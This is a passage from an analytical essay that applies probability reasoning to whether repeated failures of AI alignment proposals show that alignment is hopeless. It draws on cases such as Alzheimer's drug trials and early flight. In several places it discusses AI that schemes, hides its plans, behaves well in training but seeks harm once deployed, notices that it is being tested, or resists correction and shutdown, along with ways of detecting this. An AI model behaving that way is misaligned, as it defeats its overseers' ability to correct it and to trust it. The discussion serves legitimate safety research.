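Suppose instead that a person gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that no proposal of this kind can work, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all success rates. If the hypothesis is true, 20 failures are certain. Otherwise, the chance of 20 failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 20/21, or 1/21. The failures are therefore 21 times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Since she started at even odds, her odds are now 21 to 1, and she should be about 95% sure of the hypothesis. The next table shows the results for other starting points.

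| Prior probability that nothing of this kind can work | Probability after 20 failures | Chance that at least one of the next 20 works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 49% |
| 1% | 18% | 40% |
| 10% | 70% | 15% |
| 50% | 95% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.3% |

All five people have seen the same 20 failures and made no mistake in using them. The failures are evidence, and they move one of these people from 10% to 70%. But the last column runs from 49% to 0.3%, only because the five started with different beliefs. The person who started at 50% would be 99% sure that the next 20 proposals would fail after only 35 failures, whereas the plain rule of succession requires 1,979.

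Someone who already thought it quite likely that no alignment proposal would work can become nearly certain of it after a modest number of failures. Yudkowsky may have good reasons for that initial belief, but they have to come from understanding the problem rather than from counting failures.

The strength of the evidence from past failures also depends on which proposals count as "of this kind". Twenty failed ways of training a model on human ratings are good evidence about a twenty-first, but much weaker evidence about a proposal to build systems that don't learn from ratings at all. Twenty examples are less likely to represent a broad category well, and the thesis that everyone will die requires a very broad one.

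People who share much of the pessimists' alarm can still think a particular untested proposal has a fair chance of working. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* discusses a plan to use weaker AI systems to align stronger ones, step by step, and expects it "to work in many worlds but very much not all". Its success depends partly on whether progress is slow enough, and developers coordinated enough, for people to correct problems along the way. The failure of twenty other proposals on paper is almost no evidence about whether those conditions will hold.

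### Inferring from a search that few solutions exist

*The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), by Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, analyses a similar inference about theories that scientists can't yet test directly. For example, some physicists trust string theory partly because decades of work have produced no convincing rival.

1. A theory has some unknown number of alternatives that would fit the same facts.
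2. The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely it is that a search will find none.
3. A search that finds none therefore makes it more probable that few exist.
4. The fewer alternatives a theory has, the more likely it is to be right.
5. So a search that finds none makes the theory more probable, even though nobody has tested it.

They proved that this conclusion follows under fairly weak assumptions. One is that the search affects our confidence in the theory only by changing our estimate of how many alternatives exist. Another is that the person is unsure how many there are, because someone already certain that there were infinitely many would learn nothing from an unsuccessful search. The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size, which could be tiny.

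In the debate about AI, the theory is that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and the alternatives are alignment proposals that would prevent this. Years of failing to find one make the theory more probable. But Dawid and his colleagues also account for how difficult the search is. Researchers may have found no solution because none exists or because solutions are hard to find.

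Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that workable proposals exist and, independently, an even chance that the search for them is hard. Suppose also that years of work would miss an existing solution 10% of the time if the search is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard. The table starts with 400 equally likely cases and shows how many remain after researchers have found nothing.

| | Cases at the start | Cases in which researchers find nothing |
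|---|---|---|
| Nothing works, easy search | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing works, hard search | 100 | 100 |
| Something works, easy search | 100 | 10 |
| Something works, hard search | 100 | 90 |

Nothing works in 200 of the remaining 300 cases, so the probability that nothing works has risen from 50% to 67%. The probability that the search is hard has also risen, from 50% to 63%. The person would now be 91% sure that nothing works if she had known that the search was easy, but only 53% sure if she had known that it was hard.

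The search for a solution may have been hard relative to the effort people made. For most of the years in question, at most a few hundred people worked on alignment full time, and they had no access to systems like today's. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that none of his argument is about anything being impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. MIRI's hope for a global ban fits the same view, since the ban would give alignment researchers time to catch up, and they would have little use for that time if no solution existed.

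In the example, the first search had a 25% chance of finding something. After it fails, a second search of the same size has only a 6% chance, while one involving ten times as much work has about a 23% chance. The years of failure are therefore better evidence that another small effort would fail than that a much larger or longer one would. They support the pessimism of someone who expects superintelligence soon more than that of someone who thinks alignment is hopeless at any speed.

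### How reliable are the critics?

Critics sometimes reject good proposals, a possibility this section has so far ignored. Suppose 10% of proposals are good, and a critic rejects 95% of the bad ones and 50% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 are bad and the critic rejects 855 of them. The other 100 are good and the critic rejects 50. So 50 of the 905 rejected proposals are good. Rejection therefore lowers the chance that a proposal is good from 10% to about 5.5%, which is useful information but far from a refutation.

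If the critic rejects 20 proposals and his errors are independent, there is about a 68% chance that at least one of those proposals was good. In the next table, 10% of proposals are still good and the critic still rejects bad ones at the same rate, but the rate at which he rejects good ones varies.

| Good proposals that the critic rejects | Chance that a rejected proposal is good | Chance that at least one of 20 rejected proposals is good |
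|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 68% |
| 95% | 10% | 88% |

In the last row, the critic is as likely to reject a good proposal as a bad one, so a rejected proposal keeps its original 10% chance of being good. The same is true if the critic rejects everything. Even with an excellent critic, there is an 11% chance that at least one of the 20 rejected proposals is good.

When a critic has rejected every proposal, we should consider whether he would reject any proposal at all. The critic with the 50% error rate would approve about two of every 20 proposals, and would reject all 20 only about 14% of the time. A critic who rejects everything would do so every time. If we started with a 20% chance that a critic rejects everything, 20 rejections in a row should raise it to about 65%. The record could also mean that good proposals are much rarer than 10% and the critic hardly ever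 approves a bad one. We can't tell which explanation is right from his verdicts alone.

To measure a critic's error rate, we would need cases in which he judged a proposal and people later learned whether it worked. There are no such cases for superintelligence. We could look instead at Yudkowsky's record in other areas, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls his record of dramatic technology forecasts mixed at best. In 1999, for example, when he was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would kill everyone by default. This is a reason to give his confidence less weight, but it is weak evidence about how well he judges alignment proposals, because forecasting when a technology will arrive is a different skill from finding the flaw in a design.

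Agreement among critics is weaker evidence than it seems if they learned from one another or joined the debate because they already found the problem hard. For a similar reason, a commenter in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* objected to calling the debate one-sided. Perhaps hardly anyone who follows MIRI's arguments closely defends a particular proposal, but the commenter guessed that 95% of machine-learning researchers were not seriously worried about alignment at all. That guess looks too high now, since about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. But the point about selection still holds, and it applies to optimists too, because people who think a method is promising are more likely to take a job developing it.

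Yudkowsky's rejections of alignment proposals are more meaningful because his stated standard is low. In *AGI Ruin* he says he doesn't care how a proposal works, or whether it gives AI the ideal values, as long as it offers a significant chance that anyone survives. A critic who demanded perfection would reject many proposals that were good enough. If Yudkowsky applies the standard he describes, he rejects proposals because he thinks they would kill everyone. He could still be wrong about that, so the reasons he and others give matter most.

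### Plans that fail for the same reason

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, using about 5,000 years of recorded mornings, but added that someone who understands why the sun rises can be far more certain than a count of past sunrises justifies. Likewise, someone who understands why alignment proposals fail could be far more certain about the next one than the tables above justify.

Soares offers such an explanation in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), which reviews about a dozen plans and research directions, including standards for truthful AI, collections of narrow AI services, and interpretability. He thinks most of them avoid the same central difficulty, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will work well far outside the situations it trained in, but the good behaviour its makers taught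 it will not carry over in the same way. He asks what in each plan would keep the system pursuing the intended goals when that happens, and in most cases he finds no answer.

The commenter in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* describes a similar complaint with a medical comparison. Yudkowsky is like someone who worries about ageing, while a crowd of people say they agree with him and then propose treating cancer with radiotherapy. Their treatments might be good, but even a hundred more of them wouldn't stop the patient from dying of old age.

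A shared cause of failure is a much better argument against the next proposal than a count of past failures. Suppose a hotel guest plugs 20 phone chargers into a wall socket and none of them works. If he knows nothing else, he might still hope that the 21st will. If he then finds that the socket has no power, he can be nearly certain that the next charger will fail, even if he had tried only one. But he has learned nothing about whether a battery pack would charge his phone, because a battery pack doesn't need the socket.

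One of Harms's criticisms is a clear example of a cause of failure that carries over from one proposal to the next. Bentham's Bulldog suggests reading a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming, giving it fake opportunities to misbehave, and building an AI lie detector. Harms replies that catching a system scheming doesn't tell anyone how to fix it, and that more training might only teach it to hide its plans better. This objection applies to all three ideas and would apply to any other that only detects bad intentions. It is weaker against a plan that uses detection to decide when to stop building such systems. Harms treats that as a separate stage of the argument because it relies on governments or companies to act on the warning.

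The reason one alignment proposal fails may not apply to the next. Harms objects that an AI trained on human approval will learn its trainers' bad opinions, so slaveholders would get an AI that argued for slavery. But Anthropic also trains its model Claude with feedback from AI systems that apply a written set of principles, so Claude depends less on what each person approves of. Harms objects to this too, asking how anyone could write down the correct morality or know that they had done so. That may be a good objection, but it is a new one, and earlier failures are much weaker evidence about the next proposal when critics need a new objection each time.

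Extra plans that ignore Soares's obstacle add little to the chance of success, because the obstacle could defeat them all. If there is an 80% chance that it is real and defeats every plan that ignores it, no number of such plans can raise the chance of success above 20%. Extra routes to catastrophe add little to the risk for the same reason when they share a requirement.

The pessimist's confidence is similarly limited. If the obstacle is her only reason to expect failure, and a large collection of plans would otherwise almost certainly include one that works, she can be 99% sure that they will all fail only if she is about 99% sure that the obstacle is real and fatal. The plans that critics rejected on paper can't give her that confidence. Soares rejected them because they had no answer to the obstacle, and he would have done so whether or not it was real. Their rejection is therefore almost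 no evidence that the obstacle is real, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would be circular to reject the plans because of the obstacle and then cite their rejection as evidence for it.

The evidence for the obstacle has to come from somewhere else, such as theory, the comparison with evolution, or experiments on existing systems. Researchers disagree about what that evidence shows. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* argues that the way people form their values is not very complex and doesn't depend on principles very different from those behind current deep learning. It disputes Yudkowsky's arguments against aligning the present kind of AI rather than proposing a new kind that avoids the problems he describes. Others argue that good values may carry over to new situations more easily than abilities do, because judging whether an outcome is good is often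 easier than bringing it about. Defenders of Soares answer that a superintelligence could certainly judge what people want, and that the difficulty is getting it to care. This disagreement is about how training shapes goals, and more rejected plans would not help settle it.

Soares's argument is also weakest when applied to the proposals that matter most, those designed to address the central obstacle. Harms himself works on corrigibility, the attempt to build an AI that accepts correction from people and doesn't seek power or resist being switched off. If this worked, a system whose values had gone wrong would still let people correct it. Harms says his own work isn't enough to make him hopeful, and other researchers may find a fatal flaw in it. But a long list of plans that ignored the obstacle is weak evidence about a plan that addresses it. To estimate the chance that corrigibility will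 work, we have to examine how it is supposed to work and how attempts at it have gone.

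## Errors in reasoning from repeated failure, with cases from other fields

Other problems have resisted years of work, and in several cases we now know how the search ended. These cases show how easily people can conclude too much or too little from repeated failure.

### Counting one idea many times

Between 2017 and 2019, drug companies gave up on five Alzheimer's drugs that blocked an enzyme called BACE1. The brain uses this enzyme to make amyloid, a protein that builds up in people with the disease. All five drugs reduced the amount of amyloid the brain made, but none slowed patients' decline. Because the drugs worked in nearly the same way, the fourth and fifth failures added little to what researchers knew about Alzheimer's drugs in general.

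Statisticians meet this problem when they survey several people from the same household, whose answers tend to be alike. They use a formula for how many independent results a set of similar ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of results and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one result doesn't help predict another, and 1 means that they always match. If each alignment proposal has a 10% chance of working and the correlation is 0.3, learning that one has failed lowers the chance for another to 7%, and learning that one has worked raises it to 37%.

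The formula is based on how precisely the results estimate an average. With *n* independent results, the variance of their average is the variance of a single result divided by *n*. If every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large, so we divide *n* by that factor to get the equivalent number of independent results. For 20 failures with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so they are equivalent to about three independent failures.

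| Correlation | 20 failures are worth | 200 failures are worth | The most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The rule of succession gives the next proposal a 1 in 5 chance of success after three failures, compared with 1 in 22 after 20. Someone who started at even odds that nothing of this kind can work would be 80% sure of it after three failures and 95% sure after 20. These figures are rough, because the formula describes averages and nobody has measured how correlated alignment proposals are.

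Correlation does, however, strengthen the evidence against a close copy, so the five failures are an excellent reason to expect a sixth BACE1 drug to fail. But it can be hard to tell in advance which drugs are close copies. By 2019, at least three antibodies against amyloid had also failed in large trials. Then lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, slowed patients' decline in a trial that reported in 2022. The difference probably lay in details such as which form of amyloid it attached to and how much it removed, and a list of past failures would not have shown that these details mattered.

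Optimists make the same mistake when they count failed predictions of doom. Someone might list 50 prophets who used scripture to date the end of the world, and conclude that predictions of disaster are always wrong. If the correlation between those prophecies is 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as two independent failures, and they have almost nothing in common with an argument about how companies train AI. The count also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. Predictions of smaller disasters sometimes come true. In 2002, the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* warned that a strong hurricane could flood the city. No such flood happened in the next two hurricane seasons, but in 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed more than a thousand people.

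### Which past problems are comparable?

In 1901, after their latest glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot before them, had died after a crash five years earlier. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 model wings, and found that a figure for air pressure that engineers had used since the eighteenth century was much too high. In October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, and the brothers flew that December.

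Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) uses the example of flight to argue that people can rarely tell when a new technology will arrive, even two years beforehand. The point applies equally to alignment. Suppose 99% of researchers would feel stuck if a solution were thirty years away, and 90% would if it were two years away. Learning that a researcher feels stuck would then favour the longer wait by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

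In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat stated what is now called Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole cube is the sum of two others and that the same is true of every higher power. In 1908 a prize of 100,000 marks attracted 621 attempted proofs within a year, all wrong. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, using mathematics that nobody had in 1908. The 621 failures were almost no evidence that the theorem had no proof, because the people who sent them in would have failed whether or not a proof existed.

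The search for Alzheimer's drugs has had a more ambiguous result. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 244 compounds tested in patients between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved one, a failure rate of 99.6%. By the rule of succession, the next compound had less than a 1% chance of success, but the odds that at least one of the next hundred would succeed were about even. American regulators fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and a similar antibody, donanemab, in 2024.

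People still argue about whether these drugs count as a success. In lecanemab's main trial, 1,795 people were given either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Those on the drug got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on the placebo. Supporters describe this as a 27% slower decline. Critics say that patients and their families would hardly notice a difference of 0.45 points, and that the drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In 2024 the body that advises England's health service said in draft guidance that the benefit was too small to justify the cost. An alignment method with a similarly partial effect might be valuable as one safeguard among several, or it might be worthless if a small flaw in a superintelligence's goals is enough to kill everyone.

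A long search can also end in proof that the goal is impossible. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. More than 2,000 years later, in 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. His proof applies only to those tools, and adding two marks to the ruler makes the division possible.

We can't estimate the chance that alignment will succeed by averaging these four cases, because people remember them for how they ended. Late successes make good stories, and most ideas that went nowhere have no popular history, so anyone who collects famous cases will overestimate how often persistence succeeds.

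Lists of unsolved problems have the opposite bias. Suppose a field starts with 50 easy problems, each with a 20% chance of being solved in any year, and 50 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. After ten years, researchers will have solved about 49 of the 100. About 45 of the 51 left will be hard, and someone who looks only at those 51 will see no successes and may conclude that the field makes no progress.

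Something like this may have happened in alignment. *How hard a problem is alignment* reports that its author has become more optimistic over the last half-decade, partly because some earlier concerns don't apply to language models. The author guesses that 10–20% of the work is done, and a critic who lists only the remaining difficulties will miss that progress. The author still doesn't expect the field to finish in time.

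The essay also compares problems by person-years of work instead of calendar years. On that measure, its author thinks alignment looks harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. The difference matters because the field was tiny for so long. If the number of full-time technical researchers grew steadily from about five in 2012 to about 150 in 2022, they did fewer than 800 person-years of work over that period. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak, who did that much work in less than a day. Extra people don't help equally with every problem, though. Most of Apollo's workers were building things that engineers had already designed, while Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem almost alone for seven years.

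Optimists who cite the Wright brothers also need to say whether they are counting eventual successes or successes on the first attempt. Several inventors had built full-size powered machines that failed, and the Wrights' own machine stalled after about three seconds on its first attempt, three days before it flew. None of these failures prevented anyone from trying again. If MIRI is right that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone, the relevant figure is how often a new technology works the first time, and even a high rate of eventual success would be little comfort.

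### Do past failures show that the current ideas are wrong?

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar inference, the pessimistic induction. It concludes that today's successful theories are probably false because many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. He thought one could find about six of these for every successful past theory that we still accept.

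Peter Lewis, and later P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, objected that this ignores base rates, meaning the share of theories that are true to begin with. Suppose every true theory succeeds in experiments and only 5% of false ones do. If 8 out of 1,000 past theories were true, those 8 succeeded along with about 50 false ones, which matches Laudan's ratio of six to one. If 300 out of 1,000 present theories are true, they succeed along with 35 false ones, so about 90% of successful theories are true. Success is an equally good sign of truth in both periods, and the long record of error came from how rare true theories used to be.

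The share of alignment proposals that are good may also have changed. People wrote many of the early proposals before anyone had a capable AI system to study, so the failure of those proposals is weaker evidence about proposals from researchers who have worked with such systems for years. But this is only a reason to think the share could have changed, and an optimist still needs evidence that it has improved.

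The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that much of the case for catastrophe dates from the 2000s, when MIRI's picture of future AI didn't look much like today's deep learning. He is unsure which of the old concerns still apply, including whether AI would want to dominate the world or would be a brilliant strategist, so he lowers his estimate of the danger. Bensinger replied that deep learning makes him more worried, because it produces systems that nobody understands and gives their makers few ways to control what happens inside them. Both could be right, since a new technology can make some old arguments obsolete and provide new ones.

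The philosopher Kyle Stanford drew a narrower lesson from the history of science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of. Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence equally well and were later accepted. For example, Darwin thought that particles from all over a parent's body gathered in the reproductive organs and shaped the child. He seems never to have considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

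Stanford's argument suggests that researchers often miss solutions that exist, which weakens any inference from "we found no solution" to "there is no solution". But researchers can also overlook ways for a method to fail, so the same argument weakens an optimist's inference that a method will work because every known objection to it has been answered. Stanford's examples come from fields where a better theory did exist, so we can't use them to estimate how often a search fails because there is nothing to find, as with trisecting an arbitrary angle using only a compass and straightedge.

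### Arguments that reach us through a filter

A reader can correctly weigh every argument she has heard and still reach the wrong conclusion if she has heard an unrepresentative selection. Suppose there are ten independent arguments for catastrophe and ten against, and each should double the odds in its direction, so that together they cancel out. If people have found and publicised nine of the arguments for catastrophe but only three of those against, the ones she hears will have a combined likelihood ratio of 2⁶, or 64, and she will move from even odds to a 98% probability of catastrophe.

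Sempere thinks the debate about AI has a filter of this kind. A small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for the danger, and no community has put similar effort into arguments against it. He quotes a member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compared this to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so a fair-minded newcomer may find that the defenders have an answer to everything. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is under one in a million will usually work on something else, which leaves the best sceptical arguments undeveloped. The same member acknowledged that defenders of evolution had also collected many replies to creationists. A view can therefore be true even if most of the arguments come from its supporters, but winning debates is then weaker evidence for it.

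Sempere also describes advocates who say that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting the danger, and that they can convince each one separately. Suppose there are five such objections and each reply has an 80% chance of being right. If the replies are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one is wrong. A newcomer who hears only the reply to her own objection won't notice this.

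Bensinger thinks the filter is much weaker than Sempere suggests. He says people may have put more effort into arguments against the danger, but that most of it was shallow, like trying to win an argument at work. He also says the field is old enough that further searching will turn up few important new arguments on either side, so readers can judge the existing ones for themselves. In the example, the filter would stop mattering once people had found all twenty arguments, but by Bensinger's own description, most of the deep searching has been on one side. Bensinger also argues that wider society puts more pressure on people to dismiss the danger than his community puts on them to accept it. That is plausible, and it would create a filter in the optimists' favour for people who hear about AI mainly from outside that community.

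Part of their exchange concerned Soares's criticism of Carlsmith's staged estimate, which Sempere had felt pressure from people around him to treat as settled. Bensinger found the criticism convincing but agreed that it was too strong to say it had "debunked" the idea that catastrophe requires many steps. He pointed to Soares's list of things that must go right for humanity to survive. Sempere answered that Soares had listed his beliefs but given few reasons for them. He also complained of a pattern in which someone raises a doubt about catastrophe and an advocate offers a reply of variable quality, then feels free to be as confident as possible. Bensinger asked for an example and asked whether Sempere was accusing him or Soares of this.

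It is an error for anyone to become more confident in a claim than they were before hearing an objection just because the objection has been answered. Suppose a reader puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 50%, and a new objection would lower it to 40% if it were sound. If a reply is 70% likely to defeat the objection, she should end up at 47%. Even a reply that was certain to defeat it would only return her to 50%.

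Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable over the last decade, and that "alignment research" and "capabilities research" became hard to tell apart. If so, much of the work that people count as failed attempts at alignment hardly addressed the central problem and is weak evidence of how hard it is. Ngo has also written that the rationalist community, the mostly online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, often treated informal arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were. One reader of *What just happened?* proposed a simpler explanation for the field's record, that making AI more capable was always much easier than aligning it, which would make the record a worse sign for the future.

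Selection also affects which evidence for optimism readers see. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. One person coded this small pilot, and the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as about 28%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations. But people who develop an alignment method usually want it to work, and a reader who sees only the successes they report can't tell how many tests went badly.

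### When an equally informed person disagrees

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. That is alarming but far below 99%, though his estimate isn't strictly conditional on somebody building superintelligence with present methods.

In the comments under Harms's essay, one commenter defended Yudkowsky's confidence by saying that 99% is not especially high and that he was more confident than that of many things. Another replied that he was too, but asked how many of those beliefs several people like Christiano considered more likely false than true. The second commenter couldn't think of one of his own.

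Philosophers study this question with cases like David Christensen's, in which two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Most people think each should become much less confident in her own answer. If we treat Yudkowsky and Christiano like the two friends and average 99% and 22%, we get about 60%. If four people agree with Christiano and one with Yudkowsky, the average is 37%. The result also depends on the method of averaging. For Yudkowsky and Christiano alone, averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 84%. Either method would require Christiano to become much more worried, so an optimist who argues for deference has to raise his own estimate as well as ask pessimists to lower theirs.

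The comparison fails if one of the friends has made a mistake that the other can point to. Yudkowsky's defender alleged such a mistake when he said that researchers with lower estimates place too much hope in possibilities nobody has thought of. Whether this is true of Christiano depends on how likely he thinks known methods are to work. To reach a 78% chance of avoiding a takeover, someone who gave known methods a 10% chance of working would need to expect unknown methods or good luck to save humanity in 76% of the remaining cases, which is a lot of hope to place in the unknown. Someone who gave known methods a 60% chance would need to expect this in only 45% of the remaining cases.

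Christiano is closer to the second person. He expects AI to become powerful gradually enough for researchers to learn from weaker systems and get help from them. In a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, he agreed that people might have only one chance to align the first system able to take over, but denied that this prevents them from learning much beforehand. Yudkowsky thinks that hope is mistaken. He may be right, but then Christiano's mistake is about how AI will develop, which is what they disagree about, so either could use his own view of that to call the other less reliable.

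Yudkowsky gives a better general defence of holding firm in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He says that a person who knows more about a subject can justifiably rule out possibilities that a beginner can't, and that the beginner shouldn't call this overconfidence just because she is still unsure. For instance, he is very confident that someone could build a mind equal to a human one with less computing power than a brain uses, because evolution had little time to make human reasoning efficient. This defence works well against people who know less than Yudkowsky, but it is much weaker against Christiano, who has built and tested some of the methods in question.

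### The "trick that never works"

Yudkowsky has also argued from repeated failure against forecasts of when AI will match people. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a partly imaginary debate that runs from 1988 to 2020. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second and expected AI to match it when supercomputers reached that speed, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AI still didn't match the brain. Ray Kurzweil later used a brain estimate 2,000 times as high. Someone on the internet instead added up all the computation in the evolution of the brain, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that human-level AI was a long way off.

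In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy that combined several comparisons of this kind. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the report put the chance of world-transforming AI arriving at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky answered, "It's never worked. It's never going to work." He noted that the report's median was about thirty years away, and cited an old joke that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away.

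Three failures can't justify saying "never", since the rule of succession would still give the fourth attempt a 1 in 5 chance of success. In a more careful passage, Yudkowsky agrees that past failures may justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism", and that someone who has corrected one mistake may deserve a fresh hearing. His main argument is that all these forecasts make the same mistake of assuming that AI will need about as much computation as biology did, though the two use it in completely different ways. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

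In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander thinks the report's date of around 2050 is no longer plausible, so Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner. But Alexander blames a different mistake from the one Yudkowsky described. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. She had based her estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, and had said that she spent less time on this part than on any other. This error and some smaller ones led her to expect the effective computing power available for training to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

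If human-level AI needed a trillion times the effective computing power available in 2020, growth by a factor of 3.6 a year would provide it in about 22 years, and growth by a factor of 10.7 a year would provide it in about 12. Alexander reports that a later version of the model gives a date of 2030 with the measured figures. He also says that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected, which would have made such calculations useless, has not appeared.

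Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cotra's date, but her method may have been closer to working than he thought. Nobody can check Alexander's corrected forecast until AI reaches the level it describes, and Yudkowsky had predicted that people would find some trend that fitted in hindsight. Alexander's correction is less arbitrary than that, because it mostly changes the value of a quantity already in Cotra's model, but he made it with five years of data that she didn't have.

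The same distinction applies to alignment proposals. One that fails because of a single wrong assumption may work once that assumption is corrected, but one that shares a fatal mistake with all its predecessors will not. In 2020, a critic could not have told from the number of failed biological forecasts which kind of failure the next one would be.

Yudkowsky also brings up his failed forecasts from 1999 and says they don't show that nobody else can do better. By that standard, the fact that he, Soares and Harms found no alignment method doesn't show that nobody else can find one.

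## Why refuting a proposal is easier than showing that one works

A critic can refute an alignment proposal by describing one realistic situation in which it would fail. A supporter who says it works is making a claim about every situation the system will meet, including those nobody has thought of. Critics therefore have the easier job, which may partly explain why they have refuted so many proposals.

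The pessimist's claim that no method works is also easier to refute than to prove. A method works only if the system behaves acceptably in every situation, so one serious failure shows that it doesn't. The pessimist claims that every method fails in at least one situation, which a single working method would disprove. Twenty refuted proposals don't establish that claim any more than twenty successful tests establish that a method works. But anyone who offers a working method as a counterexample must first show that it works, which is hard. Until somebody builds a superintelligence, neither side can easily prove the other wrong.

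How easily a proposal can be refuted also depends on what "works" means. Hardly anyone in this debate demands perfection, and Yudkowsky says he would accept a method that offered a significant chance that anyone survives. To refute the claim that a method meets that standard, a critic has to show that failure is likely enough to leave no significant chance of survival, not just that failure is possible.

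### What a clean record of tests can show

Suppose a developer tests a system on *n* tasks, drawn at random from those it will face in use, and the system passes them all. If it fails a fraction *p* of such tasks in general, the chance of passing all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%, meaning that any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time.

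| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A 0.1% bound on the failure rate would be excellent for a spelling checker, but it offers little reassurance about a system that people will use a billion times and whose first serious failure might leave no chance to recover.

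Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied this problem for aircraft software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Regulators wanted flight-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, and we know nothing else about it, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody could test a program for long enough. They concluded that testing can't establish such low failure rates, and that engineers who claim them need strong evidence of another kind.

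AI developers can run many copies of a system at once, and a million copies would complete three billion hours of testing in 125 days. Making the test tasks resemble the real ones is much harder. For example, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Part of its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. But Ariane 5 gained sideways speed faster, and one number became too large for the space the programmers had set aside for it. The Ariane 4 flights had not revealed this problem because Ariane 4 never reached those speeds.

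With AI the gap could be wider, because a system may notice that it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an engineering assistant that behaves well throughout training but looks for chances to do enormous harm in the real world. Even billions of samples might not expose it. The centre, which Christiano founded, hopes to estimate such risks from a network's internal structure instead. If a catastrophic action required 20 independent internal features to be active together, and each was active one time in a hundred, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But the features might not be independent, because a system that deliberately chose to do harm might activate all of them at once. In the centre's experiments so far, its methods had not done better than an existing technique that samples rare cases more often.

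### Searching for a story of failure

If tests can't settle the matter, researchers can still look for flaws on paper. Christiano described how he does this in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of a training method, then tries to think of any plausible story in which it produces an "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning one that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. If he finds such a story, he rejects the method or tries to repair it. He also rejects methods that would cost too much to compete with ordinary training.

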